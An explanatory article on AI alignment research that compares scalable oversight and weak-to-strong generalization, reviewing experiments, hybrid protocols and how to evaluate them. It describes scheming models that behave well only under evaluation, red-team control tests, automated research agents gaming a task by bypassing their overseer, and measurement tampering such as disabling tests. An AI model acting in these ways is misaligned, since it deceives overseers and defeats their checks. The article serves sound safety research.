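# Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization as compatible approaches

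## What problem do the two approaches address, and what had OpenAI just reported?

Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization are two families of methods for training AI systems that are more capable than the people supervising them. Scalable oversight improves the supervisor's judgements, usually with help from AI, so that they keep up with the system in training. Weak-to-strong generalization leaves the supervisor unchanged. A capable model learns from a weaker supervisor's flawed labels and performs better than that supervisor. The term refers both to this effect and to the methods meant to increase it.

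Both approaches respond to a limit of ordinary machine learning. Developers pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, then finetune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of labelled examples. A label may be the right answer to a question or a record of which of two responses a person preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chat assistants in 2023, developers use these preferences to train a reward model that predicts which responses people will like. They then train the assistant to give responses that the reward model scores highly.

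Training on human labels works while the labeller knows more than the model. Once the model knows more, the labeller will mislabel answers they don't understand well enough to judge, and training will reward the model for matching those mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A person reading the code cannot reliably tell whether it does what the user asked or whether it is safe to run. If reviewers approve code because it looks right, training reinforces writing code that looks right, whether or not it is.

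In December 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan, with Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, wrote about this problem in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They argued that the two approaches address the same problem in different ways, and that researchers should treat them as a single research direction and combine them freely.

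Radhakrishnan allows that training on weak labels might still go well if the labeller labels only the cases they feel sure of, or if the real pattern in the data is easier to learn than the labeller's biases. Weak-to-strong generalization depends on the second possibility.

### Strengthening the overseer

Critiques are the simplest form of scalable oversight. When a person has to choose between two technical answers but cannot judge either one unaided, they can ask a model to point out the flaws in each. This helps only if checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, someone who could not have written a proof may still see that its fourth step divides by zero once the model points to that step.

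In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's errors. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI tries to convince a judge who asks questions, and with a judge who answers alone. Debate, too, relies on checking being easier than doing, since the judge has to assess objections that the judge could not have raised. False claims must also be harder to defend than to attack, or the more skilful debater wins regardless of the truth.

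Amplification is a method based on task decomposition, so it requires a task that can be divided. A person splits the task into parts, gives them to copies of a model and combines the results, so that the person and the copies together do better than the person would alone. This suits summarizing a long book, because different copies can take different chapters, but it does not suit a problem whose difficulty lies in one insight, because the part that contains the insight is as hard as the original problem.

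Burns and colleagues observe that these methods exploit some special structure in the problem. Where that structure is missing, the methods have little to offer. Radhakrishnan adds that the boost to the overseer has to persist as the supervised model improves. One way to achieve this is to use the model against itself, since a stronger debater then faces a stronger opponent.

Researchers can test such methods by sandwiching. They pick a task on which the model is more capable than the overseer, but for which better judgements exist, such as those of experts. The overseer trains or uses the model without seeing those judgements, and the researchers then check the result against them. For example, non-physicians might work with a model on medical questions while the researchers withhold doctors' answers.

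### OpenAI's experiment

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human overseer in this arrangement with a small language model. They asked whether a large model would copy the small model's errors or avoid them.

One reason to hope for the second is that a large pretrained model may already have a good internal representation of the task. In that case, the overseer's labels don't have to teach it anything new, only indicate which of its existing abilities to use. Jan Leike, one of the team, gives an example in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. To get true answers to questions nobody can answer, one might train a model on questions people can answer, though less accurately than the model could, and hope that it generalizes the concept of truth.

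The experiment has four steps:

1. Finetune a small pretrained model on ground truth, meaning the correct labels. This model is the weak overseer.
2. Have the overseer label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included.
3. Finetune a large pretrained model on the overseer's labels alone. This is the strong student.
4. Finetune another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when its labels are right.

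The researchers then score all three models on test examples with known answers and compute the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak overseer) / (ceiling − weak overseer)

If the overseer gets 60% of the test examples right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only matches its overseer scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels scores 1. A student that does worse than its overseer scores below 0. Because PGR is a share of the gap between the overseer and the ceiling model, it doesn't show how large that gap is. Scores of 60%, 61% and 62% would also give a PGR of 0.5.

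The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. With plain finetuning alone, students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, though the margin depended heavily on the task.

The best results came from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, which the team had converted to binary classification. PGR exceeded 20% even with very weak overseers and far larger students. It rose as either the overseer or the student got larger, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

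On chess puzzles, where the model has to name the best move in a position, PGR was close to zero with the smallest overseers but could exceed 40% when the gap between overseer and student was small. For a given overseer, PGR fell as the student grew. This trend is a problem for anyone hoping to supervise ever stronger models with the same human labellers.

In the third setting, the student predicted which of two chatbot responses people preferred, using the data OpenAI collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were close in size. This is the weakest result and arguably the most relevant, since developers use reward modelling to align their systems. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF without further work will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. Several additions to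 plain finetuning improved results, including an extra training term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions, but none worked in every setting.

The student's success is somewhat odd because it is trained to match the overseer. With unlimited data, a perfect fit to the weak labels would mean copying every error, and a PGR of zero. The experiments showed some movement towards this. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then started to fall during the first pass through the training data. Theorists have proposed several things that might limit the copying. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity in the student, stronger or different regularization (constraints that discourage a close fit to the labels) and stopping training early.

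### Two differences from human oversight

Burns and colleagues concede two ways in which their arrangement differs from people supervising a superhuman model. Either could make the results too optimistic.

Future models may easily imitate human errors. A system that has read an enormous amount of human writing will be good at predicting what a person would say, including wrong answers, and training on human labels could lead it to output those predictions. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small language models. The larger students matched their overseer's errors less often than the smaller ones did, which suggests that a small model's errors are hard for a large model to copy. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, repeats the warning that this difference between the experiment and future training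 could make generalization harder.

The test tasks may also have appeared in pretraining. Simple science questions like those in one of the 22 datasets almost certainly occur somewhere in GPT-4's training text, along with good human answers, so the student may have been recalling human-level answers it had already seen. A superhuman model won't have superhuman answers to recall, because nobody will have written them. To partly address this problem, the team used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a much stronger vision model that had seen no classification labels in pretraining. The student still did significantly better than AlexNet, so the effect does not require leaked labels, but the experiment doesn't measure how much leakage raised the scores on language tasks.

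### Where the effect stands in 2026

All of those figures date from 2023. The basic effect has since held up outside OpenAI. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter one, and found a positive PGR on all 21 language datasets where there was a gap to recover. Later work has moved beyond classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, for example, describes training a strong model on a weak model's sequences of actions in interactive tasks, including failed attempts.

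The effect is much less dependable when the overseer labels material unlike what it learned from. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained an overseer on ordinary photographs, then had it label corrupted versions. For 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the student did worse than its overseer. They compare this to a radiologist misreading scans from an unfamiliar machine, and people supervising superhuman work would often be in that position. Their remedy trains the student on several weak overseers at once and learns which to weight most heavily. It beat the alternatives by more than 30% on shifted tasks, but it depends on some overseers being better than others. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, examine a related failure, in which the student becomes confidently wrong in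 the overseer's blind spots, where the overseer's labels don't correct it.

There is also better evidence now that weak-to-strong generalization depends mostly on pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the experiment on hundreds of intermediate snapshots of two open model families. Early snapshots failed to surpass their overseers, and the effect appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining continued. This fits the idea that weak labels draw out abilities the student already has. It does not rule out leakage, because longer pretraining both improves a model's general representations and exposes it to more test-like material.

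Methods for raising the score have improved a great deal with the help of some ground truth. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the overseer's internal activations whether a label is correct, and kept only the labels it rated highest. On general-knowledge questions, students trained on the filtered labels were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on correct labels in five of eight pairings, and better in one. EleutherAI had tried filters that learned only from the weak labels, without success. The filter in *Trust Functions* needs a labelled dataset, though this can be a different and easier one from the same kind of task. It transferred poorly between kinds of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

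The recovery measured in those results also depends heavily on the baseline. Uzunoğlu and colleagues start from the untrained student's score, while PGR starts from the overseer's. In one pairing, the overseer scored 52.6%, the untrained student 79.4%, and the student trained on correct labels 87.0%. By the PGR formula, the student would have recovered 78% of the gap before any finetuning.

The highest reported PGR came from automated researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a chat-preference task, similar to the one on which OpenAI had its worst results. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test data partly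 guided their search. Some also tried to game the task. On a coding problem, for instance, agents bypassed the overseer by running the code to see whether it worked.

Transfer to new data is therefore the more informative test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding on tasks the agents had not worked on. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics and made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried another leading method, which had reached 0.78 on the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect this was because they elicited preferences from the base model through a single forced choice between A and B, and they have not yet tried richer methods.

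## In what sense are the two approaches compatible, and how would they be combined?

Scalable oversight improves the labels, and weak-to-strong generalization improves what the student learns from them. Radhakrishnan therefore calls them "two orthogonal approaches to the same problem", meaning that either can be changed independently of the other. Burns and colleagues similarly describe generalization methods as complementary to scalable oversight, and note that their experimental set-up could be used to compare the two.

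Radhakrishnan therefore recommends that researchers mix the techniques freely, and that anyone developing a technique of one sort compare it with baselines that use the other sort or a hybrid. For example, a team might show that debate raises the accuracy of a model trained on a judge's verdicts, but that result would be less impressive if a small change to the training loss raised accuracy as much with verdicts from a judge who never heard a debate.

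Radhakrishnan also explains why researchers had studied the two approaches separately. Oversight experiments need an overseer that can follow basic instructions, while generalization experiments are most interesting when the overseer is far weaker than the student. In 2023 it was hard to meet both conditions. OpenAI's weakest overseers had about as much training compute as GPT-2, a 2019 model, and were far too weak to take part in oversight. Even the best models were barely good enough for it. He accepted that the experiments should stay somewhat separate for the time being, but wanted researchers to treat the approaches as one by the time models became existentially dangerous.

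That obstacle has since shrunk. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, to judge arguments made by more capable models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Critiques and a confidence loss

The post sketches two hybrid protocols. One collects human preferences for training a reward model:

1. A language model writes two responses to a request.
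2. A human rater can ask the model to critique both.
3. The rater picks a response and states how confident they are in the choice.
4. Developers train a reward model on the confident choices only, or on all of them with an extra loss term that encourages confident predictions.

The critiques are the scalable oversight part. The filter or the loss is the weak-to-strong part. Burns and colleagues had tested a loss of this kind, the auxiliary confidence loss:

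L = (1 − α)·CE(f, f_w) + α·CE(f, f̂_t)

- f is the student's probability that the label is 1, for example that the second response is better.
- f_w is the overseer's probability for the same thing, which serves as the weak label.
- f̂_t is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. It is 1 if f is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.
- t is the threshold, reset for each batch of training examples so that exactly half of them fall above it.
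- α is the weight on the student's own prediction, between 0 and 1.
- CE(f, y) is cross-entropy, −y·log f − (1 − y)·log(1 − f), a penalty that is smallest when f equals the target y.

Burns and colleagues gradually raised α from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students, and to 0.5 for the rest, over the first fifth of training. The student's own predictions are of little use until it has learned from the labels what the task is.

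Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two terms add up to a single cross-entropy with the target (1 − α)·f_w + α·f̂_t. The student therefore trains on a blend of the overseer's answer and its own.

For example, suppose the second response really is better, so the right label is 1. An unaided rater gives this a probability of 0.30. A critique then points out a mistake in the first response, and the rater moves to 0.45. With α = 0.5, the training targets are:

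| Training method | No critique (weak label 0.30) | With critique (weak label 0.45) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain finetuning | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Confidence loss, student's rounded prediction is 1 | 0.65 | 0.725 |
| Confidence loss, student's rounded prediction is 0 | 0.15 | 0.225 |

The critique alone raises the weak label by 0.15 but leaves it on the wrong side of 0.5. If the student is right, the loss alone moves the target to 0.65, and the two together move it to 0.725. They interfere a little, because the loss gives half the weight to the student's prediction, so the critique raises the target by only 0.075. At α = 0.75, it would raise the target by less than 0.04.

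The bottom row shows that the loss does harm when the student is wrong. It lowers a poor target of 0.30 to 0.15, and better oversight can't fully repair this. Even if the critique made the rater certain of the right answer, the target would only reach 0.5. This can happen even when the student isn't very confident, because with the threshold at 0.5, rounding treats a prediction of 0.49 the same as one of 0.01. Only early training, when α is small, or what the student learns from other examples can correct the mistake.

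### How well the confidence methods work

On OpenAI's language tasks, the loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest overseer supervised the largest student, mostly because the student copied fewer of the overseer's mistakes. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain finetuning. It also had little effect, or hurt performance, on datasets where larger models score worse even with correct labels.

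EleutherAI's results were more modest. The loss improved performance on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. OpenAI's own curves also show little effect at the model sizes EleutherAI used, so the two results are compatible.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) reports a clear case of the loss doing harm. With GPT-2 supervising a 14-billion-parameter model, the loss raised PGR from 46% to 61% on science questions and from 21% to 27% on commonsense reading questions. But on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, it lowered PGR from 4% to −11%, meaning the student did worse than its overseer.

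They then replaced GPT-2 with a 1.8-billion-parameter overseer, whose accuracy on BoolQ was 79% rather than 65%. The loss now raised PGR from 18% to 33%. With the new overseer, the student's accuracy under plain finetuning was 81% rather than 66%, so the predictions that the loss reinforced were right more often. This is one dataset, and the capability gap changed along with the labels, but better oversight made the weak-to-strong method safer to use, as a hybrid needs it to.

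Lang and colleagues also tried to address the student's mistakes directly. They trained a classifier to predict whether the student would answer a question correctly. They used the student's own label where it was probably correct, and otherwise used the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. This method beat the confidence loss on all three datasets with both overseers, but training the classifier requires correct labels from another dataset.

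The first hybrid would apply the confidence loss to preference data, where there is much less evidence for it. OpenAI got its best reward-modelling result with a different method, which first trained the student on the text of the conversations and responses without the preference labels. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports that the confidence loss helped slightly, at a low α of 0.2, in a test with GPT-2 models on comparisons of how harmless responses are.

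The hybrid's other option, keeping only the confident choices, looks weaker. Burns and colleagues kept the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the overseer was most confident. This helped only when the labels were very poor, around 60% accurate, and stopped helping at 70% to 80%. One likely reason is that confident labels tend to come from easy examples. When the researchers trained on correct labels but left out the harder examples, accuracy generally fell.

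In this version of the hybrid, the more the critiques improve the labels, the less the filter can contribute.

Stated confidence may also be a poor guide to which labels are right. Uzunoğlu and colleagues asked weak models to rate their confidence and kept the labels they rated highest. In mathematics, students trained on these labels did slightly worse than students trained on randomly chosen ones in all four pairings. In chess, they did better in four pairings and worse in four. The filter that uses the overseer's internal activations did much better overall, so bad labels can be detected, but asking the overseer is not a reliable way to do it. Human raters may judge their own confidence better than a small language model does, but these experiments don't settle that.

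Critiques could make the problem worse if they persuade the rater of something false, because the rater would then be confidently wrong and the filter would keep the error. In the benchmark by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, the true answer had less of an advantage when the judge questioned a single AI adviser than when the judge heard no argument. It had the largest advantage in debate, where the judge hears both sides. The test covered only 100 questions and one judge model, but it supports the post's choice to have the model critique both responses.

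### Amplification with noisy labels

The other hybrid starts from amplification, in which a human H delegates subtasks to copies of a language model W. Radhakrishnan calls this system Amp(H, W). A stronger model S then learns to imitate the system's answers, with noise added to the labels. The hope is that S will learn something more robust than a simulation of H and W.

The hybrid of the two approaches builds on iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which a model learns to imitate an amplified system and then serves as the assistant in the next amplified system. A forum post from November 2025, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, describes weak-to-strong training as the same procedure without the amplification step, which the hybrid restores.

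Suppose H wants to find contradictions in a long contract and gives each copy of W a few pages. Amp(H, W) will tend to miss contradictions between pages that different copies read. S, which can read the whole contract, might notice them, but it would leave them out if it imitated Amp(H, W) perfectly. The noise is meant to make perfect imitation harder.

There is a simple reason to doubt that it will be enough. If the system gives a label of 1 with probability q, and the developers flip each label with probability p, the new probability is

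q·(1 − p) + (1 − q)·p

With q = 0.30 and p = 0.20, this is 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. The noise moves the label towards 0.5 but can't move it past 0.5 as long as p is below one half. A student with enough data will average out the noise and recover the overseer's original answer, including its systematic mistakes.

OpenAI's experiments fit this. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, students copied the overseer less closely, especially early in training, but their final performance was no better.

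A more artificial experiment shows why. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The overseer could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the overseer exactly, and it barely improved on the overseer. When the researchers replaced the overseer's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student was far more accurate than the labels it was trained on. When they kept the overseer's mistakes and added random noise, the student only got back to roughly the overseer's accuracy.

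Burns and colleagues also tested what happens when the overseer is trivial to imitate. They added the overseer's label to each prompt, as a remark that the speaker thinks the answer is correct or incorrect. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although the loss still produced real gains on several tasks.

This matters for both hybrids. S should not see W's subtask answers when it learns to predict the system's final answer, and a reward model should not see the rater's comments. Leaving these out may not be enough if future models can predict people's answers anyway. The 2025 forum post argues that giving each weak label less weight only slows the imitation. It suggests capping the total influence of the weak labels, so that each additional label counts for less than the last.

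Amplification is easier to defend, because OpenAI's students recovered more of the gap when their overseers were stronger. There is also some evidence about repeating the process with S in place of W. Burns and colleagues trained a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before. This helped in chess, but made little difference on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

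Uzunoğlu and colleagues also built a chain for chess. With unfiltered labels, the largest student scored 39.1%, against 38.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model. With their trained filter at each step, it scored 48.2%, against 44.1% when it learned directly. A chain seems to help mainly when something removes bad labels along the way.

OpenAI tested neither hybrid. Its overseers were small models working alone, without critiques or delegated subtasks, so these results are evidence only about the hybrids' separate components.

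### Is weak-to-strong generalization a method?

In January 2025, a contributor to the AI Alignment Forum objected that the comparison treats two different kinds of thing as if they were the same kind. Researchers have often used "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system whose work people can't fully grade, and OpenAI's experiment is a model of that problem. On this reading, weak-to-strong generalization is a testbed for oversight methods and shouldn't be listed as one of them.

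The contributor also complained that many proposed hybrids have no clear weak-to-strong part. Sometimes the term seems to mean only the hope that a powerful model will generalize well from flawed labels. Leike concedes some of this in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, writing that using the approach on tasks without ground truth involves a "leap of faith on generalization".

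The one answer posted there partly agrees. It treats weak-to-strong generalization as a phenomenon and a research area within scalable oversight, but not as an alignment technique, because a technique should be more specific. A procedure that specified how people give demonstrations and how the student uses them could be a technique that relies on the phenomenon.

Other researchers don't agree on the terms either. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) treats scalable oversight as the problem and weak-to-strong generalization as one approach to it, alongside using AI assistance to improve the reward signal. Conversely, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues treat scalable oversight, in which the weaker party supplies the stronger model's reward, as one approach to weak-to-strong generalization. Wen and colleagues, two of whom worked on the OpenAI paper, say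 that how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision is an open research problem.

The forum contributor also asked why the strong model shouldn't be trained on its own labels if it isn't deceiving anyone. EleutherAI tried something close to this by having trained students relabel their own training data for fresh copies of themselves. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI also points out that after many rounds the student might settle on whatever pattern is most natural to it, whether or not that is the intended task. The weak labels tie the student to the intended task, which is why the confidence loss keeps them in the training target.

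Most of the post's practical advice still holds despite the objection. A researcher can switch off the confidence loss, the filter or the added noise without changing the overseer's judgements, so both hybrids have an identifiable weak-to-strong part. In the amplification hybrid, though, that part is only the noise. Since noise did not improve the final results in OpenAI's test, the hybrid may amount to ordinary amplification plus the hope that S generalizes well, which is what the contributor complained about.

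The advice about baselines doesn't depend on definitions, because it only requires researchers to train the same student on the same task in different ways and compare the results. But "orthogonal" overstates how independent the two approaches are. A confidence loss weakens the effect of a critique, and on BoolQ the quality of the overseer determined whether the loss helped or hurt. To learn what a hybrid adds, researchers will need to test each part alone as well as the two together.

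## How did the post propose to test the two approaches on equal terms?

If scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization address the same problem, researchers should be able to evaluate them with the same test. Radhakrishnan proposes one test for models that are not scheming and another for models that are. Scheming means deliberately behaving well under evaluation to pursue other goals. The division comes from work on AI control at Redwood Research, where his three co-authors worked. AI control is the search for safety measures that hold even when a model is trying to defeat them. Both tests are meant to provide evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe to use.

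### Testing without scheming

When no model is scheming, a sandwiching experiment is enough. Researchers may use any combination of methods to match the held-out answers as closely as they can, so they can compare debate, a confidence loss and a hybrid of the two by the same score. Radhakrishnan thinks it plausible that the best protocols will have elements of both approaches.

In present-day experiments, a weaker language model can take the human's place. To keep the comparison fair, researchers may train this stand-in on correct labels for examples from the same pool as the test, but they may not train any other model on those labels. OpenAI's experiment follows this rule because it used its ceiling model, which was trained on correct labels, only for comparison.

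The stand-in can train on correct labels because a human overseer would bring some competence to the task, and a small language model needs training to acquire it. The strong model gets no such labels because nobody will have them for the work developers eventually care about. This restriction matters for assistants too, because a critic trained on the correct answers could pass them on to the overseer, and the experiment would then overstate how much critiques help.

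Some of OpenAI's side experiments would break the rule. In reward modelling, Burns and colleagues reached a PGR of roughly 30% to 40% by combining extra training on the conversation text with stopping when the student did best on ground truth. They call stopping this way "cheating" and use it only to show what perfect timing could achieve. In another experiment, they finetuned the student on weak labels and then used correct labels to fit a simple linear classifier to its internal representation. Average accuracy was 78%, compared with 82% for full finetuning on correct labels. This experiment helps show what the student has learned, but an overseer without correct labels couldn't run it.

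The trained filters described earlier are a borderline case under the rule, which as worded bars only correct labels from the test's own pool. The filters can use correct labels from elsewhere. The rule also doesn't limit what researchers learn from checking their scores. Burns and colleagues compared their results with ground truth many times while developing their methods, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets throughout.

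Scalable oversight changes the score from which PGR is measured, so PGR can mislead when comparing the two approaches. Suppose an unaided overseer is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 80%. Training with a confidence loss produces a student with 72% accuracy, for a PGR of 0.6. Critiques raise the overseer's accuracy to 70%, and a student trained on the improved labels reaches 75%. The second student's PGR is 0.5 when measured from the improved overseer, which is lower than the first student's even though the second student is more accurate. Its PGR is 0.75 when measured from the unaided overseer. Researchers comparing the two approaches therefore need to use a fixed starting point or compare the students' accuracy.

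A harder problem is whether a small model is a good stand-in for a person. Burns and colleagues made several equally accurate sets of weak labels by flipping the same number of correct labels in each set but choosing different ones. In one set the errors were random, and in others they fell on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts or the examples where the ceiling model was least confident. Generalization still varied widely. Students quickly learned to copy errors on the longest prompts, but they often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

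A small model that is right as often as a person may therefore be a poor substitute if it makes different mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest, as one check, having third-grade children supervise the strongest models and seeing whether the results look similar.

### Testing with scheming

A scheming model could do well in a sandwiching experiment and behave differently afterwards, so its score would offer little reassurance. For this setting, Radhakrishnan adopts an adversarial test from an earlier forum post. A blue team submits an oversight protocol, and a red team produces copies of the untrusted model meant to undermine the protocol. The blue team must then show that the protocol still performs well when run with those copies.

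The test is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes the model schemes in whatever way most damages the protocol. Real scheming would probably be less damaging, so a pass is strong evidence for the protocol. A failure is harder to interpret, especially for weak-to-strong methods, and Radhakrishnan gives two reasons why the test may be unfair to them.

Some of these methods analyse the model's internals. The red team can challenge them only if it is allowed to shape those internals directly, which he doubts real scheming models could do. The methods would then look much less robust than they probably are. The other reason is that control evaluations assume researchers will make little progress in understanding which solutions training tends to favour. Weak-to-strong research is largely an attempt to make that progress, so the test assumes from the start that this research will fail.

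However, he writes that it is unclear how anyone could gain significant confidence that weak-to-strong methods will work on scheming models, though he doesn't think this problem is fatal.

A commenter on the post expects that some scalable oversight methods will look good in the adversarial test, and that no one can produce a weak-to-strong method that does. On this view, scalable oversight is the more reliable response to models that subvert their overseers whenever they expect to get away with it. The prediction is plausible because weak-to-strong generalization depends on how the student extends its training to new cases, and in this test the red team supplies the student. Scalable oversight also uses the untrusted model, as a critic or debater, but an overseer outside the red team's control makes the final judgement. The commenter offers no experiment to support the prediction.

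Burns and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming that pretrained models will be highly intelligent but lack long-term goals, and therefore won't be deceptively aligned (only pretending to share their developers' aims). They plan to draw out such a model's abilities and use them to build an aligned successor, which might have goals of its own. They don't consider this assumption valid by default, and say researchers should test it, work to make it true, or limit the damage if it is false. The assumption also covers only models fresh from pretraining, and a model that has since gone through long reinforcement learning could be different.

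Radhakrishnan concludes that researchers can score protocols in both settings, decide how much each setting matters and compare the protocols "on equal footing". That holds well without scheming, but with scheming the same procedure gives results that mean different things for the two approaches. When a debate protocol fails, the red team has found a weakness that a real model might share, whereas a method that reads internals may fail only because the red team used a power that no real model has.

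The comparison therefore depends heavily on how likely scheming is and how much one discounts the unfair failures. If the commenter is right, a developer who takes scheming seriously would rely on scalable oversight for safety and use weak-to-strong methods mainly to improve performance. Hybrids would also need both tests, because a component that gives weight to the student's own judgement can help when the student is honest and do harm when it isn't.

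### Training where people can check the work

Both tests need ground truth, which some of the most important work lacks. Radhakrishnan is especially interested in getting AI systems to do safety research, where people often can't tell whether an answer is right. He suggests finding other subjects that are just as hard but easier to check.

Tasks fall roughly into those people can do, those they can't do but can evaluate, and those they can neither do nor evaluate. Developers might naturally rank these by difficulty, supervise AI on the easier tasks, and hope for difficulty generalization, in which good behaviour carries over to harder ones. Burns and colleagues call a version of this easy-to-hard generalization, where the overseer labels easy examples reliably and leaves the hard ones unlabelled.

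Radhakrishnan thinks the order is partly an accident of history. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as hard as AI safety research, but people have put far more work into cryptography and so have made more progress. He chose cryptography as the example because a protocol, like a safety case, has to withstand a determined adversary, though he says he doesn't know the field well.

Developers could therefore train AI on hard problems in checkable subjects, with strong supervision, and rely on domain generalization to carry good behaviour over to safety research. His intuition is that domain generalization is easier than difficulty generalization, and quite likely to be enough for most of the work of making transformative AI safe, though he says this is far from guaranteed. (Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution.) He has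 in mind a step like the one from cryptography to another branch of computer science, and would probably agree that domain generalization is harder than difficulty generalization for a step from cryptography to population ethics.

Researchers could also use the same subjects for testing. Because people can check the answers, researchers could run sandwiching experiments on the models they plan to deploy instead of extrapolating from weaker ones. But a scheming model could probably distinguish the test subjects from the real work and behave well only in the test subjects. Radhakrishnan also expects difficulty generalization to become necessary eventually, though probably after transformative AI, when safety research may be much more advanced.

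A forum comment from 21 December 2023 separates two uses of this idea. Researchers might use checkable subjects only to choose a training method, or they might train the model itself on them. The commenter is more confident about choosing a method. For example, researchers could test whether a technique lets non-specialists get good string theory work from a model, with string theorists as the held-out judges. They would repeat this across several subjects, tuning the technique on some and evaluating it on the rest.

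Even if the model isn't scheming, training it on the checkable subjects adds the risk that it will learn to predict what people would conclude from the evidence available to them, instead of learning to give true answers. In subjects where that evidence is good, both kinds of learning look the same, so the tests would not reveal the difference. The commenter also expects similar subjects with usable ground truth to run out at some point, probably once models are moderately superhuman.

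Later results support testing on several subjects. For example, the best method from Anthropic's automated researchers transferred much better to mathematics than to coding. But both subjects have known answers, so this doesn't show what happens when a model moves to work that people can't check.

That step is hard to measure because the target subject lacks the answers needed to score it. Expert opinion can substitute for those answers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The experts discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only the 92 pairs for which they reported a strong preference. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

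Guessing would score 50%, and with only 92 pairs the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points, so the model may be barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark because automating safety research requires models that do well on tasks whose results are hard to verify. The score suggests that skill in subjects with checkable answers hasn't carried over to this kind of judgement.

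The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody trained a model on one subject and measured the change in another, as Radhakrishnan's proposal calls for. A model can also agree with experts without being right about which proposal would work, and human researchers agree with each other only about three-quarters of the time. One reader objected that the humans had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the model had used little reasoning and no web search, so both might do better with more effort.

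### Measurement tampering and special structure

On 23 December 2023, Greenblatt published a follow-up, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*. In it, Greenblatt is more pessimistic about weak-to-strong methods meant to work on any problem, and more hopeful about problems with special structure to exploit.

OpenAI's confidence loss relies on the model representing what is true more prominently than what its overseer would say. Greenblatt thinks the opposite is very likely for a model pretrained on human writing. He considers OpenAI's failure to find a method that reliably improves results some evidence that no robust general method exists, and a benchmark on extending oversight to hard-to-measure subjects weak evidence of the same.

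One team's first attempts can't show that a method is impossible, and Burns and colleagues present theirs only as proofs of concept. Weak-to-strong results have improved greatly since then, but the newer methods transfer unevenly between kinds of task, which still fits Greenblatt's view.

His preferred special case comes from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). Measurement tampering occurs when an AI system manipulates several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. For example, a system asked to fix a program might disable the tests that check the fix. The paper introduces four text datasets for evaluating ways to detect tampering, each with measurements of whether some outcome occurred and a model that predicts those measurements well.

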